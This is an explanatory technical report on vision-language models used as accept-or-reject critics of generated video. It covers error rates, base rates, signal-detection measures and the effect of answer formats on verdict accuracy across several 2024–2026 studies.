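# Vision-language models as accept-or-reject critics of generated video

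## What a video critic does and how its errors are counted

A vision-language model (VLM) takes images or video frames together with text and answers in text. Developers use VLMs as critics to check the output of video generators, which turn a written prompt or a starting image into a short clip. The critic receives a generated clip and a stated requirement, and returns a verdict of accept or reject. Accepted clips go on to a viewer, a benchmark score or a training set, while rejected clips are discarded or generated again.

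A critic errs when it accepts a bad clip or rejects a good one. Two critics may accept equally many bad clips for different reasons. One may be unable to tell good clips from bad, while the other can tell them apart fairly well but accepts most of them anyway. These problems have different remedies, so the measures have to distinguish between them.

### From frames to verdict

*Don't Read the Log* (Xu, 2026) describes a test in which one prompt asks for a woman who picks up a red mug and then drinks from it. Wan2.2, an openly available text-to-video generator, turns the prompt into 81 frames at 16 frames per second, about five seconds of video. Software picks 16 evenly spaced frames, so roughly four in five never reach the critic, and shrinks the chosen frames until the short side measures 336 pixels. The critic, a VLM, receives these frames with an instruction that casts it as a "strict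 video verifier" and a requirement, here that the woman drinks from the mug. It replies in a fixed machine-readable format with "yes" (accept) or "no" and a confidence between 0 and 1.

A VLM processes the frames and the words as one long sequence and computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. A tester can therefore get a verdict from the same model in two ways, which Weng and Huang (2026) compare on recorded and computer-drawn video in *When Video Verifier Scores Mislead*. A direct verdict involves no reasoning. The tester compares the probabilities of the two possible answers at the position where the model would write its answer, and takes the larger. A bare written "yes" or "no", as in Xu's test, also counts as direct. For a reasoned verdict, the model first writes out a rationale, for which Weng and Huang allowed up to 8,192 tokens, and a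 fixed rule then extracts the last choice the model expressed. Reading the probabilities also gives a graded score for how strongly the model leaned towards accepting.

The critic's inputs vary by system. *The Flip Test* (2026) is a benchmark for video world models, which are generators that predict what a camera would see after given actions, often a robot's. The VLM receives the generated clip and a short description of the scene, but not the generator's prompt, the first frame as a separate image, or the right answer. It chooses among several possible outcomes or answers "unclear", which the scoring treats as a failure, so the result is still pass or fail.

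Developers use verdicts mainly to score generators, to filter synthetic training data and to control repair loops, which regenerate a clip each time the critic rejects it. Wang, He and colleagues (2024), in *Is Your World Simulator a Good Story Presenter?*, scored 11 text-to-video models by having VLMs mark whether each event of a short story was completed in the generated clips. Ren, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Cosmos-Drive-Dreams*, had a VLM label generated driving clips "Clean" or "Artifacted" and discarded the artifacted ones. *CollabVR* (2026) uses a repair loop that allows up to three attempts per step and includes the critic's diagnosis in the next prompt. Wrongly accepting a clip inflates the generator's score in the first use, leaves a flawed clip in the training data in the second and stops the repairs too early in the third.

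### The robot critics of 2024

An early test of the idea came from robotics. A robot can reach its goal in a way nobody wants, such as handing someone scissors points first, and no programmer can list every such mistake in advance. In *Task Success is not Enough*, Guan, Zhou and colleagues (2024) asked whether a VLM could catch these mistakes. They collected 175 videos of 51 household tasks, most of them recorded with a hand-operated grabber in place of a robot's gripper. They arranged the videos into 114 test cases, each including bad behaviour and a good version of the same task. They gave GPT-4V, OpenAI's VLM at the time, up to 30 frames per video, asked it to describe any undesirable behaviour, and told it there might be none.

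If any reported problem counts as a rejection, GPT-4V rejected 93% of the bad videos and 94% of the good ones. Many of the reported problems involved things that had not happened. Guan and colleagues counted 116 such errors in 262 critiques of bad videos.

Although GPT-4V's verdicts on single videos were worthless, the model had a fair amount of usable information. Its knowledge of what counts as bad behaviour was apparently adequate. When the researchers replaced the frames with a written narration, GPT-4 located and explained the bad behaviour in 110 of the 114 cases. Given a good and a bad video to compare, GPT-4V preferred the good one 95.6% of the time, though it also invented a flaw to separate two videos of equal quality. When people told it which events in its critiques had not occurred, it withdrew most of the false complaints and then accepted 98% of the good videos, along with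 22% of the bad ones.

Later robotics systems let the VLM make the final decision. *V-CAGE* (2026) has Gemini 3 look at an image of a simulated scene after each sub-task and return 0 or 1. V-CAGE keeps the robot's trajectory as training data only if every answer is 1. *RoboGaze* (2026) uses VLMs to examine clips generated by robot world models, and one of its tests is to select the clips worth keeping as demonstrations.

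### Two error rates and a base rate

Counting errors requires an answer key. Xu made one by inspecting six frames from each clip, recording whether the second event took place, and excluding clips that were too ambiguous to call. (A very quick sip between two of those six frames would have escaped the key as well.) The result was 50 good clips and 59 bad ones. Qwen3-VL-8B, an openly available VLM with 8 billion parameters, accepted 96% of the good clips and 19% of the bad, which corresponds to these counts:

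| | Critic accepts | Critic rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good clips | 48 | 2 | 50 |
| Bad clips | 11 | 48 | 59 |

The false accept rate is the share of bad clips that the critic accepts, here 11 of 59, or 19%. The false reject rate is the share of good clips that it rejects, here 2 of 50, or 4%. Each rate uses a single row of the table, so adding more good clips of the same kind would not change either one. Precision is the share of accepted clips that are good, here 48 of 59, or 81%. It uses a column of the table, which combines good and bad clips, so it depends on the base rate, the share of clips that are good before filtering, which is 46% here.

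*Beyond Prompt Imitation* (2026) reports its critic's errors in full. The critic answers checklist questions about 954 reference clips, and must confirm true items and reject plausible false ones. It wrongly rejected 7.5% of the true items and wrongly accepted 7.6% of the false ones. Both rates are averages over easier and harder material. The critic rejected 27.0% of the true items on questions about the order of events, and accepted 12.9% of the false items on questions about how many people or objects appear.

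Someone about to run a filter usually wants to know the precision, and the two error rates give it only in combination with the base rate. Call the base rate p, the share of good clips accepted b (one minus the false reject rate) and the false accept rate a. Out of all clips, a fraction pb are good and pass, and a fraction (1 − p)a are bad and pass. So

precision = pb / (pb + (1 − p)a).

Suppose a critic passes 90% of good clips (b = 0.9) and 20% of bad ones (a = 0.2), and it judges 1,000 clips. If 30% of the clips are good (p = 0.3), 270 good clips and 140 bad ones pass, so precision is 270 out of 410, or 66%. If only 10% are good (p = 0.1), 90 good clips and 180 bad ones pass, and precision drops to 33%, even though a and b have not changed.

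The same formula is easier to reason with as odds. Before filtering, the odds that a clip is good are p to (1 − p), and an "accept" multiplies them by b/a. For this critic b/a is 4.5, which turns odds of 1 to 9 into odds of 1 to 2. A critic that accepts good and bad clips equally often has b/a = 1, so its accepts don't change the odds. When good clips are scarce, nearly all the possible gain in precision comes from lowering a, the false accept rate. At p = 0.1, raising b from 0.9 to 1.0 lifts precision only from 33% to 36%, whereas lowering a to about 1.1% with b still at 0.9 lifts it to 90%.

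Base rates this low do occur. In *The Flip Test*, no video model solved more than 31.3% of the pairs in the real tasks. A model solves a pair by getting the outcome right in both of two related cases.

Readers cannot work out a critic's error rates from its published precision without knowing the base rate. *RoboGaze* reports 80% precision in selecting generated demonstrations, against 71% for a rival method. If both methods chose from the same pool, the rate of accepting good demonstrations divided by the rate of accepting bad ones (b/a) was about 1.6 times as high for *RoboGaze*. The two percentages do not show whether the gain came from fewer false accepts or fewer false rejects.

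### How accuracy hides a critic that always accepts

Plain accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are correct, is worse than precision in this respect. If 90% of the clips are good, a critic that accepts everything is 90% accurate without catching a single bad clip. On an evenly split test set, the same critic is only 50% accurate. Rayeed, Ma and colleagues (2026) make this last point in *How Finely Can Vision-Language Models See Biology?* about VLMs that always answer yes when asked whether two photographs show the same animal.

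An even split does not solve the problem when accuracy is above 50%, though. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from text-only models that had to decide when to call a software tool. Two models had nearly the same balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracy on each class), 0.65 and 0.64, but gemma-2-9b seldom called the tool even when it should have, while Phi-3.5-mini called it most of the time, often when it should not have.

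The F1 score, a common summary figure, can mislead in the same way. It is the harmonic mean of precision and the share of good clips accepted. *PhyDetEx* (Wang, Wang and Zhang, 2025) tested VLMs on 250 generated videos that break the laws of physics and 250 plausible videos, some real and some generated. MiniCPM-V 4.5 accepted 97.6% of the plausible videos and 89.6% of the implausible ones, for an F1 of 68.0. Accepting all 500 videos would give 66.7, but the paper lists random guessing at 50.0, which makes 68.0 look respectable. Qwen3-VL-8B scored 77.4, about nine points higher than MiniCPM-V 4.5, but its false accept rate was 48.4%, a little over half as high.

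### Discrimination and the acceptance threshold

Signal detection theory, which comes from the study of human perception, replaces the single figure with two. It assumes that each clip gives the critic some amount of evidence that the requirement holds. Good clips tend to give more than bad clips, but the two groups overlap, and the amounts within each group follow a bell curve. The critic accepts any clip whose evidence exceeds a threshold. Discrimination, written d', is the distance between the centres of the two curves, measured in standard deviations. The acceptance threshold, written c, is measured from the midpoint between the centres, and is positive for a strict critic and negative for a lenient one.

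Both are calculated from the shares b and a using a function called z. Given a proportion, z finds the point on the standard bell curve with that proportion of the area to its left, measured in standard deviations from the centre. Half the area lies to the left of the centre, so z(0.5) = 0. About 84% lies to the left of the point one standard deviation above the centre, so z(0.84) is about 1 and, by symmetry, z(0.16) is about −1.

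Now put the centre of the good clips at +d'/2, the centre of the bad clips at −d'/2 and the threshold at c. The good centre lies d'/2 − c standard deviations above the threshold, so z(b) = d'/2 − c. For the bad clips the same reasoning gives z(a) = −d'/2 − c. Subtracting one equation from the other isolates d', and adding them isolates c:

d' = z(b) − z(a)

c = −(z(b) + z(a)) / 2

For the critic with b = 0.9 and a = 0.2, z(b) is 1.28 and z(a) is −0.84, so d' is about 2.12 and c is about −0.22. This critic distinguishes good clips from bad ones fairly well and leans slightly towards accepting. A d' of zero would mean that the critic accepts good and bad clips at the same rate.

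The table applies the formulas to the critics above and to two more that Xu ran on the same 109 clips, the larger Qwen3-VL-32B and OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini.

| Critic | Source and material | Good accepted | Bad accepted | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | Xu, generated clips | 96% | 19% | 2.63 | −0.44 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | Xu, same clips | 82% | 7% | 2.39 | +0.28 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | Xu, same clips | 98% | 12% | 3.23 | −0.44 |
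| Checklist critic | *Beyond Prompt Imitation*, questions on reference clips | 92.5% | 7.6% | 2.87 | 0.00 |
| MiniCPM-V 4.5 | Wang and colleagues, *PhyDetEx* physics test | 97.6% | 89.6% | 0.72 | −1.62 |
| GPT-4V | Guan and colleagues, recorded robot-style video | 6.1% | 7.0% | −0.07 | +1.51 |

The 32-billion-parameter Qwen model has a lower false accept rate than the smaller Qwen model, 7% against 19%, because its threshold for accepting a clip is stricter. Its d' is no higher, and its false reject rate is 18%, compared with 4% for the smaller model. GPT-5.4-mini has the same threshold as the smaller Qwen model, but a higher d' and a lower false accept rate. With so few clips, each d' value has a standard error of roughly 0.3 to 0.5, so the differences in d' could be due to chance. Chance is a less likely explanation for the difference in threshold between the two Qwen models, which is nearly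 three times its standard error.

A stricter threshold can be worthwhile. If one clip in ten is good, the small Qwen model's error rates imply a precision of 36%, and the large model's imply 57%. Whether the extra false rejects matter depends on the cost of generating another clip.

MiniCPM-V 4.5 and GPT-4V are at opposite extremes in the c column. MiniCPM-V 4.5 has an acceptance bias, meaning its threshold is so low that it accepts most clips, including bad ones. Raising the threshold would help only a little because its d' is also low. GPT-4V's d' is effectively zero, so no threshold would let it separate good clips from bad ones.

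The function z is infinite at 0 and 1, so d' cannot be computed for a critic that accepts none of 59 bad clips. Rayeed and colleagues use a standard correction that adds half a case to the count and one to the total, so 0 out of 59 becomes 0.5 out of 60.

The formulas also assume that the two bell curves are equally wide. Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, tested this assumption on three language models answering factual questions in text. It failed in all 42 conditions, with the evidence more spread out for correct answers than for wrong ones. When the widths differ, the computed d' changes with the threshold even if the underlying ability does not. A small change in d' between two prompts is therefore weak evidence that the critic has become better or worse at distinguishing good videos from bad ones.

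Comparisons between rows from different test sets are even rougher. Dong and colleagues note that a threshold estimated from plain right-or-wrong labels depends on the mix of examples in the test. Discrimination depends on how subtle the bad clips are, and Weng and Huang found that changing the type of wrong answer could change which model looked like the best verifier. The safest comparisons test two critics, or two prompts, on the same clips.

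### AUC, kappa and the word "positive"

Studies that record a graded score for each clip can measure discrimination without fixing a threshold. The usual measure is AUC, the area under the curve of b against a as the threshold moves from strict to lenient. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen good clip scores higher than a randomly chosen bad one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

In *PhysicsLENS* (2026), Qwen3-VL-32B reached an AUC of 0.75 when judging whether generated videos looked physically plausible, but only 0.57 when judging whether a video respected a physical property specified in the text. If the bell curves are equally wide, those values correspond to a d' of about 0.95 and 0.25. A good AUC does not guarantee good verdicts, because a filter runs at one threshold and, as Cacioli stresses, two models with the same AUC can have very different thresholds.

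Cohen's kappa measures how much two raters, such as a critic and a person, agree beyond what chance would produce. It is the observed agreement minus the chance agreement, divided by one minus the chance agreement. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement, and 0 is no better than chance. Subtracting chance agreement matters most when nearly all answers are the same.

*Execution Before Memory* (2026) compares a small VLM's yes/no answers on the last frames of generated videos with two checks by a larger VLM. The small model said yes 9% of the time, and the larger one said yes 2.3% of the time on the first check and 7% on the second. The two models agreed on 93% of frames for the first check and 84% for the second. Two raters who say yes that rarely would agree on about 89% and 85% of frames by chance, so kappa is roughly 0.36 for the first check and slightly below zero for the second. The human annotators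 in Weng and Huang's study agreed on 98.2% of statements, with a kappa of 0.96, because true and false statements were both common.

"Positive" may mean a good clip in one paper and a detected flaw in the next, which changes the meaning of "recall" and "false positive" too. Guan and colleagues call the good videos positive, yet their recall is the share of bad events that GPT-4V found. *PhyDetEx* switches convention within a single table. The F1 scores of its VLMs are correct only if "plausible" is the positive class, but on one of the two test sets the score for random guessing is correct only if "implausible" is. From here on, this report gives error rates as false accepts and false rejects, whatever the original papers called them, because those terms are unambiguous.

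## One-word verdicts compared with reasoned verdicts

A VLM can accept a clip when it answers in one word and reject the same clip after writing out its reasoning, or the reverse. An error rate therefore applies to a specific combination of model and answer format. Developers use four formats, which differ in what the model writes before its verdict.

### Four answer formats

A tester can read the verdict from the model's answer probabilities without having it write anything, as Weng and Huang did, or let the model write a single word. *PhysMRV* (2026), a method for judging whether the events in a video are physically possible, keeps only the first valid "yes" or "no" in the model's output.

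Other prompts put the verdict before the reason. The judge in *PhyMetric* (2026), a physics test for generated video, fills in three lines labelled ANSWER, CONFIDENCE and REASON, in that order. It is also told to reason carefully before answering, but the layout has no place for reasoning before the answer. The remaining format puts the reasoning first. In *Multi-Crit*, a test of VLMs that judge other models' answers about images, Xiong, Ge and colleagues (2025) ask for a detailed justification and then a verdict on the last line.

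Whether a VLM gives its verdict before or after its reasoning matters because it writes one token at a time, and each token can depend only on what comes before it. To produce a token, the model passes the frames and the text through a fixed stack of layers. If the first token is the verdict, the model must reach it in a single pass through those layers, and any reasons it writes afterwards can't change it. A model that reasons first can write down an intermediate result, such as "the mug is back on the table by frame 6", and use it in producing every later token, including the verdict.

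Reading a probability should give the same answer as generating a word, provided the tester reads it at the right token. GLM-4.5V, an openly available VLM, writes its answer inside a special box, so at the first position after the prompt the two answer letters together held under 1% of the probability. Weng and Huang originally read that position, and on one test GLM appeared to choose A in all 240 cases. They later found the position where each model writes its letter, and there the two letters together held at least 87% of the probability whenever the model was given a video.

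### What a one-word answer saves and loses

One-word answers take less computation and time than reasoned ones. Liu, Zhuge and colleagues (2026), in *VideoAuto-R1*, had three video models answer questions about recorded video both directly and with reasoning. Direct answers averaged between 4 and 18 tokens, and reasoned answers between 126 and 386. Total computation differs proportionally less than answer length, because the model has to read the frames either way, and in this test they took up as many as 16,000 tokens. But a model reads its input in parallel and writes its output one token at a time, so the extra writing still causes most of the extra delay.

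Short answers are also easier for software to interpret. Fan, Li and Zhuang (2026), in *Chains That See, Answers That Don't*, scored multiple-choice answers about recorded video with two extraction rules, one strict and one permissive. When Qwen2.5-VL-32B wrote only a letter, both rules gave 61.7% accuracy. When it reasoned first, the strict rule gave 56.3% and the permissive one 59.3%, so the choice of rule changed measured accuracy by three points. Some reasoned answers contain no verdict. In one of Weng and Huang's runs, Molmo2-8B ended 35 of 240 responses with lines such as "Both A and B" or "Neither".

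However, a bare "yes" does not show whether the model was nearly certain or almost undecided. Reading the model's probabilities keeps that information and lets a developer adjust the acceptance threshold. A bare "no" gives a repair loop like the one in *CollabVR* no diagnosis to put into the next prompt. A binary answer also does not distinguish a brief flicker from a hand passing through a table. For this reason, *PhysVista* (2026), which tests VLMs on physical plausibility, has them rate videos from 1 to 5, with lower ratings for more severe violations.

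### The truth-switch test

Weng and Huang asked whether a poor direct verdict means that the model lacks an ability or that the format keeps it from using that ability. They built puzzles that a model can solve only by following the middle of a video. In half the puzzles, a ball sits under one of three cups, and in the other half, three switches turn on and off. Each video is a short series of drawings. In the cup videos, the first frame shows where the ball is, each later frame shows one swap with an arrow and a printed label, and the last frame hides the ball.

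Suppose the ball starts on the left. One video shows the swaps left–middle, middle–right, left–right and middle–right, which take the ball to the middle, to the right and back to the left, where it stays. A partner video exchanges the first and third swaps, so the ball goes right, then middle, then left, and stays there. The two videos begin and end identically. The model gets one video and both histories of the ball, labelled A and B, and picks the history that matches the video. In a new conversation, it gets the partner video with the same text, and the other letter is correct.

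A model succeeds on a pair only if it gets both videos right. Always answering A scores zero, and independent guessing scores 25%. The table gives the results for 60 pairs, each tested with the two histories in both orders.

| Model | Direct, from probabilities | Written answer, at most 8 tokens | Reasoning, then verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 9.2% | 15.8% | 100% |
| GLM-4.5V | 9.2% | 7.5% | 90% |
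| InternVL3.5-38B | 5.0% | 5.0% | 70% |
| Molmo2-8B | 1.7% | 1.7% | 25% |

The direct scores fall below the guessing rate because the models usually gave the same answer to both videos. Accuracy on single videos does not reveal this pattern because it was 49–53%, about what guessing would produce.

Qwen failed partly because it had a fixed preference for one letter. In 72.5% of comparisons, against 50% by chance, it assigned A a higher probability for the video where A was correct, so it had a little ability to tell the videos apart that its verdicts didn't show. But cancelling out the preference raised its accuracy on single videos to only 61%, so adjusting the threshold would have recovered little of what reasoning recovered.

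The eight-token column shows that generating the answer does not by itself explain the gain. The prompt's wording does not explain it either, since removing a step-by-step checking procedure from the instructions changed the results by at most 7.5 points. When Weng and Huang cut the models' reasoning short and read the answer at that point, three models scored below 20% after 64 tokens and 62–84% after 256. When InternVL was asked for a concise answer but given no tight length limit, it wrote about 3,100 tokens and scored 95%.

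To find the step that fails, the researchers replaced parts of the puzzle with text. The models still scored only 10–12.5% with direct verdicts when given the starting position and a written list of swaps instead of the frames. All four scored 100% when given the written sequence of ball positions. This shows that they could compare a known history with the two options, and that reading the pictures was not the main obstacle. They could not work out where the ball was after each swap without writing out their reasoning.

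The printed labels made the puzzles easier, but they do not account for all of the gain from reasoning. When arrows were the only cue, Qwen, GLM and InternVL scored 85%, 48% and 40% with reasoning, and no more than 4.2% without it.

### The same comparison on recorded video

Weng and Huang then tested the four models on 400 recorded videos. Each time, the model chose between a true statement and a false one. One pair, for example, differed on whether some jars were partly hidden or fully visible when a phone first appeared. Reasoning did not significantly improve any model's accuracy. When the false statement changed a detail, the effect of reasoning ranged from a loss of about six points to a gain of about six, all within the margin of error.

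Reasoning lowered accuracy on another kind of false statement, which denied that the event had happened at all. Qwen's accuracy fell by about 23 points, from 66.6% to 43.1%, and InternVL's fell by about the same amount, from 86.5% to 63.6%. GLM lost about six points and Molmo about five, which could be chance.

When the researchers added denials to the puzzles, reasoning raised all four models' accuracy by 7 to 20 points, so the denials alone do not explain the losses. In the puzzles, a separate frame marks each event. In recorded video, the model has to find the event first, and if it misses the event, it will accept the denial.

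Direct verdicts also worked better on recorded video than on the puzzles. In a separate test with 400 pairs of short clips, models had to match each clip to one of two captions. Without reasoning, three of the four models matched both clips correctly in 56–64% of pairs. Reasoning changed the four models' scores by −1.8 to +5.9 points.

Both experiments differ from a critic's job because they use synthetic puzzles and recorded video, and they ask the model to choose between two statements instead of accepting or rejecting a clip. Xu's question about the woman and the mug resembles the recorded-video task because the hard part is finding the sip. A prompt in which several objects change places would be closer to the puzzles, so a direct verdict would be a poor choice for it.

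### When the reason comes last

*Catching Hallucinated Citations in Video-LLM Question Answering* (Kumar, 2026) describes a system that answers questions about a video and then checks its own claims against single frames. The first version gave a small VLM with 2 billion parameters a frame and a claim, and prompted it to judge whether the frame supported the claim, answering "YES: reason" or "NO: reason". The model flagged none of 40 claims, and its reasons consistently repeated the claim. For a claim about the colour of a car in an animated film that has no car, it output "YES: The car in the video is blue."

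The critic accepted all 40 claims, at least 11 of which were fabrications according to a later version of the system and Kumar's own inspection. Its false accept rate was therefore 100%, with a d' of zero and the lowest possible acceptance threshold. Kumar attributes the failure to the leading question. The format may have contributed, because a reason that follows "YES" cannot correct it, but Kumar did not run the same model with the reason first. Xu's critic also gave its verdict without prior reasoning, and it rejected 81% of the bad clips, though it had four times as many parameters and saw 16 frames instead of one. Kumar's result is evidence about only one small model and one question, tested on one film.

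Fan and colleagues isolated the effect of adding a reason after the verdict by comparing a letter alone with a letter followed by five numbered steps. The larger of their two models scored about two points higher with the steps, which is within the margin of error. The smaller one, with 7 billion parameters, scored 0.8 points lower under the permissive extraction rule and 3.8 lower under the strict one, partly because the strict rule could not parse some of its answers. Such an explanation is useful to a person auditing the critic, but these results give no evidence that it improves the verdict.

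### Does reasoning make a critic reliable?

The usual argument for reasoned verdicts has three steps, each of which needs separate support: the model already has enough information to judge the clip, writing out its reasoning lets it use that information, and its verdicts will therefore be more reliable.

The argument assumes that the model has already seen what it needs and that the hard part is drawing a conclusion. That was true of the cup puzzles. On three sets of questions about recorded video, Liu and colleagues found that reasoning lowered accuracy in all nine comparisons, by 0.1 to 2.1 points. It raised accuracy by 1.0 to 3.4 points on a fourth set, where the questions it helped with were typically about mathematics or physics, such as a derivation on a blackboard. Most checks on a generated clip, such as whether a woman drinks, a cup stays whole or there are still two dogs, are closer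 to the questions in the first three sets.

Reasoning can also make a model less accurate about events that are visible in the frames it receives. Weng and Huang selected 47 videos in which an object visibly left the picture and came back within the frames that Qwen received. When Qwen judged a statement denying the return, it was right 85% of the time with direct verdicts and 42% after reasoning.

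To test whether the models would write the same reasoning whatever the video contained, Fan and colleagues kept the question and swapped the video. The final letter changed in 67% of the readable cases for the 32-billion-parameter model and in 60% for the smaller one, so the reasoning did depend on the video. Yet on the real videos, reasoning lowered the smaller model's accuracy from 59% to 52% or 53%, depending on the rule used to extract the answer. A rationale that refers to many particular frames is therefore weak evidence that the verdict is right.

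The verdict must also follow from the reasoning. In Weng and Huang's sample of 440 wrong answers from Qwen, it usually did, but the reasoning was wrong. In 396 of the answers, the reasoning concluded that the event never happened. Some of these rationales first located the event at a particular frame, then dismissed it because of a detail. Another 16 answers were long and wavering, and the answer letter they ended with contradicted their assessment.

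For Qwen, though, much of the drop in accuracy came before the reasoning began. Its accuracy on denials was 62% when the prompt asked for a concise answer, but 48% when the prompt asked for a rationale, even before it had written any of the rationale. InternVL's accuracy, by contrast, fell from 80% before its rationale to 61% after it. When we compare results from two prompts, we can therefore mistake an effect of the instruction for an effect of the reasoning.

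The benefit of reasoning may also depend on the model's size. Xiong and colleagues compared judges with and without an extended thinking phase, on images and written answers. Thinking raised the average accuracy of Qwen3-VL-8B from 54% to 61% on open-ended answers and from 57% to 71% on answers to step-by-step problems. InternVL3.5-8B gained two and four points, respectively. For the larger versions, with 32 and 38 billion parameters, the changes ranged from a loss of 1.6 points to a gain of 2.5.

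InternVL's smaller gains are the cleaner estimate of the effect of thinking, because InternVL switches thinking on and off within one model, whereas the two Qwen versions are separately trained models. The standard prompt also asked every judge for a justification before its verdict, with or without thinking, so the results compare some reasoning with more reasoning and provide little evidence about one-word answers. Model size does not reliably predict whether reasoning will help either. In the truth-switch test, the 8-billion-parameter Molmo was the only model that did not score above the guessing rate with reasoning.

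A drop in one error rate may reflect only a change in threshold. In a test close to a critic's task, Weng and Huang asked Qwen whether an object reappeared, without offering an alternative statement, in clips where the reappearance was visible in the frames Qwen received. Qwen answered yes for 32% of the clips with a concise answer and 55% with a rationale, so the false reject rate fell from 68% to 45%. Without matching clips in which nothing reappeared, the false accept rate is unknown, and the improvement could come from better discrimination or from a greater tendency to answer yes.

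Liu and colleagues trained a model to answer first, then reason and answer again only when the probability of its first answer was low. It reasoned on 25% of the questions in a test of perception and on 51% in the set with the blackboard derivations. Average output fell from 149 tokens to 44 with no loss of accuracy. The method depends on the model being unsure when it is wrong. On the truth-switch puzzles, Qwen often gave A a much higher probability whichever video it saw, so a confidence check might have missed many of its wrong answers.

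### Scores from 1 to 5 in place of yes or no

In *WORLDJEN*, a benchmark for video generators, Inbasekar, Rom and Shlomovits (2026) argue against binary answers. They argue that a VLM asked whether the physics is correct tends to answer yes unless the failure is catastrophic, so nearly every generator scores close to the maximum and the benchmark cannot rank them. Their judge, Gemini 3 Flash, instead answers ten specific questions about each aspect of a clip on a scale from 1 (major failure) to 5 (flawless), with a short justification for each answer. They don't ask it for step-by-step reasoning because they say this introduces a bias related to length.

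The resulting ranking of six generators matched the ranking from human preferences exactly. This supports the procedure as a whole but does not show that the scale was responsible for the match. The study's ablations vary the judge, the prompts and the number of questions, but none compares the two forms using the same questions and the same judge. Inbasekar and colleagues' source for the tendency to say yes is a study of language models judging text.

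Averaging also removes much of the coarseness of one-word verdicts. Ten yes/no answers give 11 possible totals, and ten answers on the five-point scale give 41. Both are fine-grained enough to separate generators once a benchmark averages over dozens of prompts.

*PhysVidBench* (2025), a test of physical common sense in generated video, makes nearly the opposite choice. It argues that a VLM asked directly for a score can give the same number to a physically possible clip and an impossible one, because it responds to sharpness, realism and the presence of the right objects. The benchmark therefore converts the video into a text description and has a language model answer targeted yes/no questions about it. Both benchmarks replace one general question with many specific ones, and that change may matter more than the scale.

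A filter that uses a rating scale still needs a cutoff for accepting clips, but someone can choose it after seeing the distribution of scores. If a lenient judge gives good clips 5 and bad ones 4, a cutoff of 5 separates them, but no cutoff can fully separate them if both groups receive a mixture of 4s and 5s.

### Evidence from generated video

Few studies directly compare verdict formats on generated video. None of the experiments described above tests one critic on the same generated clips with several verdict formats and reports false accepts and false rejects for each. The closest evidence comes from reward models, which score generated clips so that developers can train generators towards higher scores.

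In *Think, then Score* (2026), the model writes out its reasoning, and a separate step then produces the score. The paper contrasts this with UnifiedReward-Thinking, which writes the reasoning and the score as one text. In the examples shown, poor reasoning often led that model to a wrong score, and models that write their scores as tokens sometimes gave two different clips the same score. The separate scoring step could still tell such clips apart. These cases are illustrative, but they agree with Qwen's results on recorded video, where a faulty rationale usually led to a wrong verdict.

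*VR-Thinker* (2025) lets a reward model fetch more frames while it reasons. One experiment compares the frames the model chose with random frames from the same video, to test where the reasoning directs the model's attention. In another, removing a training reward that encourages this kind of visual reasoning hurt performance more than the other changes to the auxiliary rewards. Both experiments measure how often the model agrees with people about which of two clips is better. A model can do that well and still be useless at accepting or rejecting clips one at a time, as GPT-4V's record on household tasks showed.

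## Why critics tend to accept flawed video

A critic may accept most flawed clips because it is biased toward accepting clips, because it cannot tell good clips from bad ones, or both. Some critics have only one of these faults.

Qwen3-VL-8B is biased toward accepting clips, but it can distinguish plausible clips from implausible ones. On the physics test that Wang and colleagues built for *PhyDetEx*, it accepted 93.6% of the plausible clips and 48.4% of the implausible ones, which gives a d' of 1.56 and a c of −0.74. If the bell curves for plausible and implausible clips are equally wide, moving the model's threshold to the midpoint between them would cut the false accept rate from 48% to 22% and raise the false reject rate from 6% to 22%.

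*OSReward* (2026) tests VLMs that judge whether software agents completed tasks on a computer. On the hard part of the test, Gemini 3.1 Pro accepted 61.6% of the successful attempts and 38.4% of the failed ones. Its bias toward accepting or rejecting (c) is therefore zero, but its ability to tell success from failure (d') is only 0.59. If one attempt in ten succeeded, keeping only the attempts it accepted would raise the share of successful attempts from 10% to 15%.

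InternVL3.5-8B accepted almost every event in IntPhys2, a set of simulated clips in which half the events are physically impossible, and failed to distinguish the possible events from the impossible ones. *PhysMRV* reports that it accepted 98.6% of the possible events and 98.8% of the impossible ones, which gives a sensitivity (d') of −0.06 and a response bias (c) of −2.23, where negative c means a bias toward accepting.

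### Open models on physics tests

All 11 untuned models in the *PhyDetEx* test were biased towards accepting clips. The prompt asked whether the motion "adheres to the real world" and told the model to begin its answer with "Yes" or "No". The models rejected between 2% and 16% of the plausible clips, but accepted between 38% and 90% of the implausible ones. MiniCPM-V 4.5 was the most lenient.

These clips resemble what a working filter would receive. Wang and colleagues generated videos from ordinary prompts, then had people pick out the ones that broke physical laws and explain how. In one example, someone pours water but the level does not rise, and the edge of one container passes through another. The VLMs judged this a common, realistic action. The plausible half of the test includes 102 generated clips and 148 real ones, so a critic could not score well by rejecting everything that looked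 generated.

Larger models did not always catch more implausible clips. Qwen2.5-VL with 32 billion parameters caught 35.6% of them, while the 7-billion-parameter version caught 57.2%. But the larger model also accepted more of the plausible clips, 96.4% against 86.4%. It discriminated between the two kinds at least as well (d' of 1.43 against 1.28), but missed more implausible clips because its threshold for accepting a clip was much lower (c of −1.08 against −0.46).

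*PhysMRV* reports accuracy separately for possible and impossible events on three tests. Two of them, IntPhys2 and GRASP, contain simulated scenes rather than the output of video generators. The third, ImplausiBench, pairs 150 plausible videos with 150 implausible ones and offers several specific answers to choose from.

| Critic | Test | Good accepted | Bad accepted | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
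| InternVL3.5-8B | IntPhys2 | 98.6% | 98.8% | −0.06 | −2.23 |
| Qwen3-VL | IntPhys2 | 75.9% | 76.1% | −0.01 | −0.71 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | GRASP | 98.1% | 98.7% | −0.14 | −2.15 |
| Qwen3-VL | GRASP | 94.5% | 97.8% | −0.41 | −1.81 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | ImplausiBench | 95.3% | 67.9% | 1.21 | −1.07 |
| Qwen3-VL | ImplausiBench | 98.7% | 71.3% | 1.65 | −1.39 |

Both models accepted about 70% of the bad clips on ImplausiBench, but they could still tell many of them from the good ones. They could not do this on the simulated tests. Qwen3-VL rejected only about 157 of the 4,096 GRASP clips, and about 112 of those showed possible events, so its rejections were less accurate than random guessing.

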